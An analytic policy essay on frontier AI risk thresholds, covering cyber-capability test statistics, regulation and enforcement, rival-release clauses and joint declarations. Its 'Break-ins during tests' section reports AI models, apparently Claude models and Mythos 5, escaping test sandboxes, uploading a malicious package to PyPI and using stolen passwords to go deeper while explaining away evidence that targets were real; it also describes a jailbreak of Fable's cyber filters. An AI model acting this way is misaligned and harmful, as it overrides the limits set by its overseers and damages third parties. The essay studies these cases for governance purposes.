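*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains why the scope of a limit matters. American regulators set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which kept the overall risk about the same. By the same logic, a limit on all the world's AI-assisted cybercrime in a year should be much higher than a limit on one incident. SB 53 does not provide that higher figure, so someone would have to choose it.

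### One success in ten

A model crosses the cyber floor if its rate of completing The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero over a number of runs fixed in advance, with 100 million tokens per run. This test does not depend on the dollar figures. Models do better with more tokens, so a model that fails every run at 100 million might succeed with a higher limit.

In April 2026, the common floor would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards, as its own framework required. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the cyber range, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

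Anterola and colleagues require the lower confidence bound on the completion rate, calculated by the Clopper–Pearson method, to be above zero so that the result does not depend on one lucky run. The lower bound is roughly the smallest true rate compatible with the results.

But a single success is enough to meet this requirement. For one success in ten runs, the usual 95% interval starts at the rate *p* for which ten runs would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time:

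1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.0025

The lower bound of about 0.25% is above zero, so the model crosses the floor. A model with one success in 1,000 runs also crosses it, because a model with a true rate of exactly zero would never succeed. The confidence bound therefore gives the same result as a rule of "at least one success".

Luck still matters a good deal under such a rule. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of crossing the floor in ten runs and a 63% chance in 100. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of failing all ten and staying below the floor.

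AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and it completed a simulated network attack in exactly one run in ten. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On Anterola and colleagues' figures, a downloadable Kimi K3 would add about $106 billion of harm a year, more than Mythos Preview would with public access, although Kimi K3 is much worse at attacking networks.

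One way to repair the rule would be to require a lower bound above 5%, which takes three successes in ten. GPT-5.5 would then cross the floor on AISI's count of three successes but not on the two in OpenAI's system card. Anterola and colleagues avoided such a cutoff because they would have had to defend the number. Dropping the confidence bound and saying openly that one success is enough would probably be simpler. A completed attack is good evidence that a model can carry one out, and crossing the floor leads to more scrutiny rather than a ban.

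### Newer models have outgrown the range

The Last Ones was a hard test in April, but by August CAISI reported that four closed models had completed it, the best in seven out of ten runs. The test has a planted attack route, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The model's fastest run cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the models' cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network,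 and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

A floor can still be useful after the best models have passed it. The Last Ones separates Kimi K3 from weaker open-weight models. AISI found in July that one of these weaker models, GLM-5.2, got about as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. But the floor no longer distinguishes between new models from the leading developers.

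Anterola and colleagues planned for this by setting higher floors, one for finding software flaws without human help and another for breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish. Zero Energy might serve as a test for the second, but OpenAI's models have already solved it. Raising the success rate on the range from 60% to 100% increases the estimated added harm only from $67.9 billion to $79.9 billion, unless the authors also revise their guesses about attacks on well-defended targets.

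### Why there is no number for biological weapons

The same equation applies to biological weapons, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars. But Anterola and colleagues could not use past attacks to fill in any of its three terms. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a modern one succeed from start to finish, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate these quantities but have no data to check their estimates against.

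An attack can be divided into six stages: planning, acquiring the material, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading detection. Because an attacker has to succeed at every stage, help with one stage may add little to the overall chance of success. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and three physical stages each succeed one time in ten. The chance of succeeding at all four is then 1 in 2,000, and a model that made planning certain would only raise it to 1 in 1,000.

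However, an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage. If there were three independent ways to acquire the material, each with a 10% chance of success, the overall chance of acquiring it would be about 27% (1 − 0.9^3). Considering only one of them would understate the danger. Anterola and colleagues also note that automated laboratories and AI protein-design tools are making the physical stages easier, so those stages may become less of a barrier.

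Existing tests mostly measure the early stages. The best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for human experts, but this does not establish that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. In those trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences could be noise. Outsiders also cannot repeat the trials.

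Anterola and colleagues therefore only specify what a floor would need, and nobody has yet collected the expert estimates it requires. Experts would judge how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the floor if the 90th percentile of the simulated results exceeded a set level, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success. The increase would have to come mainly from help with acquiring, preparing and delivering the weapon, since models already help a great deal with planning.

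The method produces a number for cyber attack, even though developers' wording differs a great deal. It does not produce one for the lower biological threshold, where their wording is already similar, because the necessary data was missing.

### The floor for automated AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of at least five times the previous trend's pace for at least three months. They base this on OpenAI's threshold, which they consider the least demanding of the three companies' thresholds and therefore the one that all three have implicitly accepted.

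On their index of benchmark scores, the rate of progress is

*r* = (new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ time between their releases

and a developer crosses the floor if *r* is at least five times the trend rate and the releases are at least three months apart.

Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the trend of 16.4. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the floor.

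This floor is easier to check than the companies' own wording, but also easier to get around. Suppose Mythos Preview had scored 175 and Anthropic had released it 60 days later. The latest model at least three months older would have been Opus 4.6, which scored 152 and came out 121 days before the delayed release. The same model's pace would have been about 4.2 times the trend, which is below the floor. Anterola and colleagues note that companies could delay releases to stay below the floor, and that auditors might then need to see models before release.

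Their trend also depends on only two earlier models, and they read the scores off a chart. A proper baseline would use more models.

The floor also applies regardless of what causes the progress. A developer that bought enough computers could cross it without automating any research, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds require AI to be the cause. Anterola and colleagues defend this by arguing that very fast progress is dangerous whatever causes it. Their argument is reasonable, but leaving out cause makes the floor stricter than the companies' thresholds in this respect, so the companies have not already agreed to it.

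### Could the method cover government texts?

Anterola and colleagues take a dollar figure from SB 53 but do not translate the laws themselves into expected harm. Doing so for SB 53 would require at least three changes. The calculation would have to produce the yearly chance of an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths, not the total harm from all incidents. California would have to define how large a chance counts as a "material" risk. The modellers would also have to leave out cyberattacks directed by people, since SB 53 covers only those a model carries out without meaningful supervision. These changes would remove most of the $67.9 billion.

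The EU Code of Practice is a better fit. Developers that sign it must estimate risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the Code gives only high-level examples of risk estimates and no specific guidance on how to express uncertainty. EU regulators could fill this gap by asking every developer to state its risk tiers in the same units.

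Murray and colleagues designed their method with all four of the Code's main risks in mind but have tested it mainly on cyber attack. They acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline, because people cannot lose control of AI in a world without it. All the harm would then count as added harm, and there would be no record of past losses to start from.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the IDAIS statement contain no figures. Modellers could estimate the harm a system might do, but they would have no numerical threshold to compare the estimate with until someone put a number on words such as "serious".

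The method does not suit absolute prohibitions. The EU bans employers from using AI to read their workers' emotions, however small the expected harm, so estimating that harm in dollars would not help anyone decide whether an employer had broken the ban.

Governments would also have to contribute data. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on how many malicious groups exist and what they can do. Without that intelligence, a developer has to guess N, the first term in the equation.

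## What happens when a red line is crossed

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor that would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards if its model crosses the line, but nobody could enforce this. Other texts impose fines, require reports to a state agency or let a regulator suspend a service. The table lists who judges whether someone has crossed the line, what has to stop, and the maximum penalty.

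| Text | Who judges | What has to stop | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | Mostly national authorities | The banned use or sale | 7% of worldwide yearly turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | Whatever the Commission requires, up to a recall of the model | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
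| EU Code of Practice | The developer, then the AI Office | Development, release or use, while the risk is unacceptable | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general and the courts | Nothing automatically | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended | The state attorney general and the courts | Nothing automatically | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
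| US export controls | The Commerce Department | Access by foreign nationals without a licence | Criminal and civil penalties |
| China's rules on generative AI | The internet regulator | The public service | Suspension, and fines under other laws |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The science ministry | Whatever the ministry orders the developer to correct | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | The government, which can investigate and advise | Nothing | None |
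| IDAIS statement, UK guidance, China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody | Nothing | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Company leaders, on the advice of staff | Release at High, development too at Critical | None |
| Anthropic's main policy | Company leaders, with the board for some decisions | No general promise to pause since version 3.0 | None |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Internal committees | Release, and some large internal uses | None |
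| Meta's framework | Company leaders | Release at its high level, development at its critical level | None |
| xAI's framework | The company | Release | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | The developer | Deployment or development | None |

Most of these judgements start from the developer's own tests, but the Act lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also demand documents and require a developer to add safeguards or restrict sales. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

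A 3% fine would be $60 million for a developer with revenue of $2 billion. The Code of Practice covers training as well as release, but the developer judges first whether its risks are acceptable. If the AI Office disagreed, it would have to show that the developer had broken the Act, because the Code is voluntary.

### Breaking a shared rule and breaking your own

The EU bans anyone from selling a social scoring system, whereas California's SB 53 sets no common limit on what a model may do. The California State Assembly noted in its analysis of an earlier version that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans, and the final law kept this approach. A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't publish a framework, doesn't follow the one it published, doesn't report an incident, or misleads the public. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the attorney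 general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose two developers train equally dangerous models. One has promised not to release any model that can attack well-defended networks until its filters stop 99% of requests to carry out such attacks. The other has promised to "consider additional measures". Both release their models with filters that stop 90% of these requests. California can fine the first developer for breaking its promise, but the second has probably complied with the law.

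SB 53 holds each company to its own published promises, so a stricter policy carries more legal risk. This also makes developers harder to compare by their violations, since the company with the most might still be the safest. Lawyers have a reason to remove numbers and deadlines from a framework before publication, so a vague framework may come from a careful company with cautious lawyers.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have separate documents for legal compliance, which contain the promises California can most easily enforce. Their main policies still have some legal weight because, as the law firm ZwillGen explains, SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to follow its main policy could violate the law even if its compliance document promised less.

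The fine itself is probably too small to change much. For the developer with $2 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.05% of a year's sales, and bad publicity would cost it more. A good argument for California's approach is that legislators did not have to choose a capability threshold that might have been out of date within a year, and developers can improve their policies without waiting for a new law.

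The first version of the RAISE Act passed by New York's legislature would have set a shared line for large developers by barring them from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act drops that ban and follows California's approach, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

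Outsiders will see little of this reporting. California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) noted that companies may have trade secrets removed even from the copies that legislators receive. The state will publish its first report on incidents in 2027.

### China's control over launches

Chinese regulators act earlier than American ones. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator. The regulator can delay a launch and can suspend a service that breaks the rules, and companies cannot relax these requirements by changing their own policies.

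But the assessment is mostly about content, such as whether the model refuses enough of the banned political questions. A model could pass and still be able to copy itself or attack a power grid. The rules also don't apply to a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public, so they would not cover automated AI research.

On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could cover training as well as public services, but until the government publishes them, there is no threshold to compare with anyone else's.

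### Clauses for when a rival goes first

Several developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for OpenAI to do this, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. It would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

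Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, in which the company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Since version 3.0, the company has relied less on such a clause because it now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs without promising to implement them alone. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also warned that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

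The argument for these clauses is that acting alone may not reduce total risk, because attackers can use a rival's model instead, while the careful developer loses customers and influence. The argument against them is that each developer ends up waiting for another to cross the line first, and if everyone has such a clause, one careless release can free the whole industry from its promises.

Which argument is stronger depends partly on how easily attackers switch models. Suppose three developers each face 1,000 attackers a year and have safeguards that stop 99% of attacks. One developer then weakens its safeguards to 90%, and the other two respond by weakening theirs to 92%. The table shows how many attacks succeed.

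| Safeguards | If attackers stay with the model they use | If all attackers move to the weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| All three stop 99% | 30 | 30 |
| One developer drops to 90% | 120 | 300 |
| The other two then relax to 92% | 260 | 300 |

If attackers switch freely between models, using the clause adds no harm, because the model with the weakest safeguards already determines the number of successful attacks. If they don't switch, using the clause more than doubles that number, even though both developers that used it kept stronger safeguards than the rival that went first. Real attackers are probably somewhere in between. Criminals compare tools, but they also have habits and paid accounts, and may need a capability that only one model has.

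The argument for the clauses is much weaker for loss of control. An attacker can use one company's model in place of another's, but the escape of one company's model doesn't make the escape of another's less harmful, so the two risks add up. A clause limited to misuse would be easier to defend than one that covers every danger in the framework.

SB 53 does not prevent developers from using these clauses. A developer that invokes a clause in its published framework is still following that framework. It can also revise the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for developers to break their commitments without the public knowing, but does little to stop them from withdrawing them.

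Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes a slowdown within one company from an industry-wide slowdown, which it says requires verifiable coordination between companies and government. A rule that bound every developer would remove most of the reason for the clauses, since no developer would have to worry about complying alone.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

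Three episodes in 2026 show what can happen in practice. In the first, the US government forced two frontier models offline, although no published red line required it to.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went to the public with strong filters against cyber attack, while Mythos had fewer filters and went to a small group of trusted defenders. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its filters. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

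President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models ten days earlier, but it created only a voluntary scheme. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Anthropic's main policy had no cyber threshold for the model to cross. The department instead used export law to notify a single company by letter that it needed a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

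Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had this power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered the legal framework at least plausible, because export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might contain such information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical, because a user who types a question never receives the model's weights, and regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The regulation the department cited also concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from all countries.

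The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The bypass therefore added almost no danger beyond that posed by models already on the market. Some other bypass might still have unlocked Mythos's full abilities, though nobody had found one.

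No published standard defined how serious a bypass had to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. With such a scale, both sides could at least have argued about the same four questions.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also had Anthropic promise to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises. This arrangement resembles a conditional commitment,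 but the government can enforce it and it applies to one company.

After the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if companies stayed out of the voluntary scheme, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the Anthropic order had not needed a review by other departments.

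The US government finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. If the framework contains federal red lines, outsiders cannot compare them with anyone else's. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

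### Break-ins during tests

In the second episode, models did real damage, but almost no red line applied. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. It disclosed this on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were supposed to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had mistakenly left the connection open.

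Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Within about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos used passwords from that system to get further into the company's systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

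It is hard to find a text that these models clearly violated:

- The IDAIS line covers systems able to cause serious financial losses. These attacks mostly used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and Anthropic reported no losses on that scale.
- Anthropic's main policy had no cyber threshold.
- SB 53 required no report, because nobody was hurt and its rule on deception excludes tests.
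- The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but exempts research and testing before release.

Anthropic acted without any of them. It stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a break-in, and told the affected organisations four days later, though it had trouble reaching one. It later paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to seal its test environments, state what is off limits and monitor each run. This request closes a gap in most red lines, which bind the developer but not the firm whose network the model escapes from.

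Anthropic's first account was too generous to its models. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and noted with cautious optimism that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the incidents many times and found that this model usually kept attacking, so the earlier stop might have been luck. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now called the behaviour misaligned because the models explained away the evidence and acted recklessly.

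Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. But the first verdict came from the company that had trained the models, after a week's work, and under most safety frameworks the developer's own verdict is the only one.

The EU's AI Office later judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

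The main obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, which seems to cover these break-ins because they all happened during tests. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and nobody planned for the models to attack real systems. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission may instead argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If it loses, the EU's rules on loss of control will mostly apply only from a model's release, although a model can escape well before then.

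It is also unclear which incidents developers must report under the EU AI Act. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that developers might not have to report future ones. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv noted that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before developers have to report it.

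### OpenAI's two pauses

In August OpenAI held back parts of its work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level for cyber attack, and on 18 August it also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. A published line had some effect this time, although OpenAI decided what to stop and when to resume.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. No threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes such an event, but the pause was a broader response than the company had made when a model approached the framework's highest threshold.

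OpenAI resumed frontier training without live internet access and added a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also introduced one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. These measures are more concrete than most of the framework's wording, and a regulator could time whether a halt takes effect within 35 seconds. But no law required the pause, and no outside body decided when it ended. A company with less money or a closer rival might not have paused.

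### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have recently gained a better view of such decisions. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees' and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR is also investigating the four break-ins under an agreement that initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed.

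OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

Evaluators with this kind of access could have checked Anthropic's July account before it was published, or confirmed that OpenAI's training had stopped in September. They could also report when a developer quietly interprets a threshold more loosely than it did the year before. Unlike a bank examiner, whose agency can fine a bank or close it, METR can only publish what it finds. It also works inside these companies by agreement, and neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires a developer to give outside evaluators a permanent place in its offices.

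## Statements that governments and companies have signed together

Joint statements remove some of the guesswork about whether issuers would accept each other's wording, because every signatory has accepted the same text. Governments and companies have signed several since 2024. The signatories mostly promise procedures, such as testing models and reporting incidents, and rarely say at what point a developer would have to stop.

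### Seoul, May 2024

The closest thing to a shared limit is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no safeguards could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or release the model.

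That last promise is a real limit on development as well as release. But the companies did not agree on where to set the thresholds or which harms the thresholds had to cover. xAI later capped the share of restricted requests that its model may answer, while OpenAI set levels based on what a model could do for novices and experts. Both companies could say they had kept their Seoul promise. METR's 2025 comparison covered twelve frameworks, all from Seoul signatories, which numbered 20 by then.

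A signature also becomes a less reliable guide to a company's policy over time. Anthropic signed in Seoul, but since February 2026 its main policy has contained no general promise to pause. If Anthropic could not bring a model's risks below its own threshold, the Seoul text would require it to stop, but its current policy might not.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day. The two main dangers they named were models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers intended to work with companies on thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit, but the summit ended without any. The United States signed the Seoul statement under President Biden. China did not, though six months earlier it had signed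 a more general declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September, lists as signatories the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc reported 21 countries a day later, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) counted more than 27 heads of state and government by 24 September. The Call stayed open for endorsement, so late signatures may explain some of the difference. Finland also appears twice on the list, through its president and its prime minister.

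The signatories mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real systems without permission. This description is consistent with the summer's break-ins. The signatories do not mention biological weapons, manipulation or surveillance.

The signatories ask companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. This is an odd request to make of companies, since only a government can make testing compulsory for everyone. The signatories also don't say what should happen to a model that does badly in the tests. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

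The Call's most original idea is to convene states. Governments that cannot agree to ban models above some threshold might still agree to meet when one appears. To know when to meet, they would have to agree on the threshold, but the Call does not propose one or say who would choose it.

The meetings might also come too late. OpenAI released Astra broadly two days after confirming its Critical rating, and states could hardly have convened in that time. OpenAI would have needed to tell them in early August, when it first thought the model might be that capable. The institution would therefore need developers to warn it when they only suspect a model has reached that level, which they will be more reluctant to do.

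### The Paris declaration

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris declaration. The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omits the developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

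The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

The wording varies slightly between versions. In the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, but the Canadian version omits verification.

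The signatories name dangerous misuse, including in cyber attacks and CBRN, and risks from growing autonomy or misaligned models, including loss of control. Developers' safety frameworks cover similar subjects. The signatories do not mention manipulation, surveillance or military use, and they do not mention automated AI research by name.

In the most concrete promise, developers commit to having a reliable way to stop "model operations within their control", including while they are training a model or using it only inside the company. The promise therefore covers the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, a stage the EU AI Act may not cover because of its exemption for research. But the developers promise only to have a way of stopping a model, and do not say when they would use it. OpenAI's system for halting a job within 35 seconds would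 probably satisfy the declaration no matter how much danger OpenAI tolerated before using it.

The words "within their control" also matter because Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish the weights of some of their models and cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. If a model copied itself to a rented server, its developer might not control that copy either, although this is when people would most need a shutdown mechanism. The Global Call's example on shutdown is stricter, since it would ban developing such a system.

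Other promises have so many qualifications that a developer could keep them without changing what it does. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The signatories also promise strict compliance with rigorous safety standards, but only with standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the promise requires nothing in a country that has no such standards.

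The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for those results. If they carry this out, outsiders could compare two companies' models without reconciling two sets of private tests.

### Should tests come before limits?

CeSIA, the French centre that helps run the Global Call, said the Paris declaration "lacks teeth" and noted that it contains no shared risk limits, Stanciuc reported. CeSIA had asked for such limits in September, in its statement with The Future Society and AI Safety Connect. The three organisations objected that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" on AI that improves itself. They wanted governments to base a common threshold on the companies' limits, have independent bodies verify it, and start negotiating international thresholds immediately.

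António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has suggested a more gradual approach, in which countries could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

There is a good argument for agreeing on tests before limits. Two countries could adopt the same limit on cyber attack and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model, if one gave it ten attempts at a simulated network and the other gave it 100. Rivals may also agree on a common test sooner than a common limit, because a test does not commit anyone to stopping a model. They might later decide from the results that they need a limit.

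The danger is that the second step never happens. A developer can publish an alarming test result and release the model anyway. Nuclear testing is a mixed precedent. Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear explosions. Their work helped, but their governments took another five years to agree on a ban. The 1963 treaty went only as far as states thought they could verify, so it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

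Starting with tests seems reasonable if governments also set a date for deciding on limits. The ministers in Seoul set a date but missed it, and the Paris signatories did not set one.

### The United Nations and the end-of-2026 deadline

As president of the UN Security Council, France also convened a meeting on frontier AI on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. It was a briefing, so it produced proposals and statements of position but no shared red line.

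Several of the proposals came from company leaders. In Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI asks for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asks for narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for ways for states to evaluate frontier models. Many countries would probably sign such a ban, partly because members of the Biological Weapons Convention are already forbidden to make those weapons. The ban would add much more if it also specified how well developers' models must resist giving that kind of help.

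The governments disagreed more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more cooperation and for giving development and security equal weight (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Russia's representative argued that each state should decide on its own controls. Any of the three countries can veto a resolution, so the Council is unlikely to adopt binding limits soon.

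The organisers of the Global Call had put more hope in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. Their timetable called for the Dialogue to define a set of red lines in July. In late November, Guterres was still saying that countries needed to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

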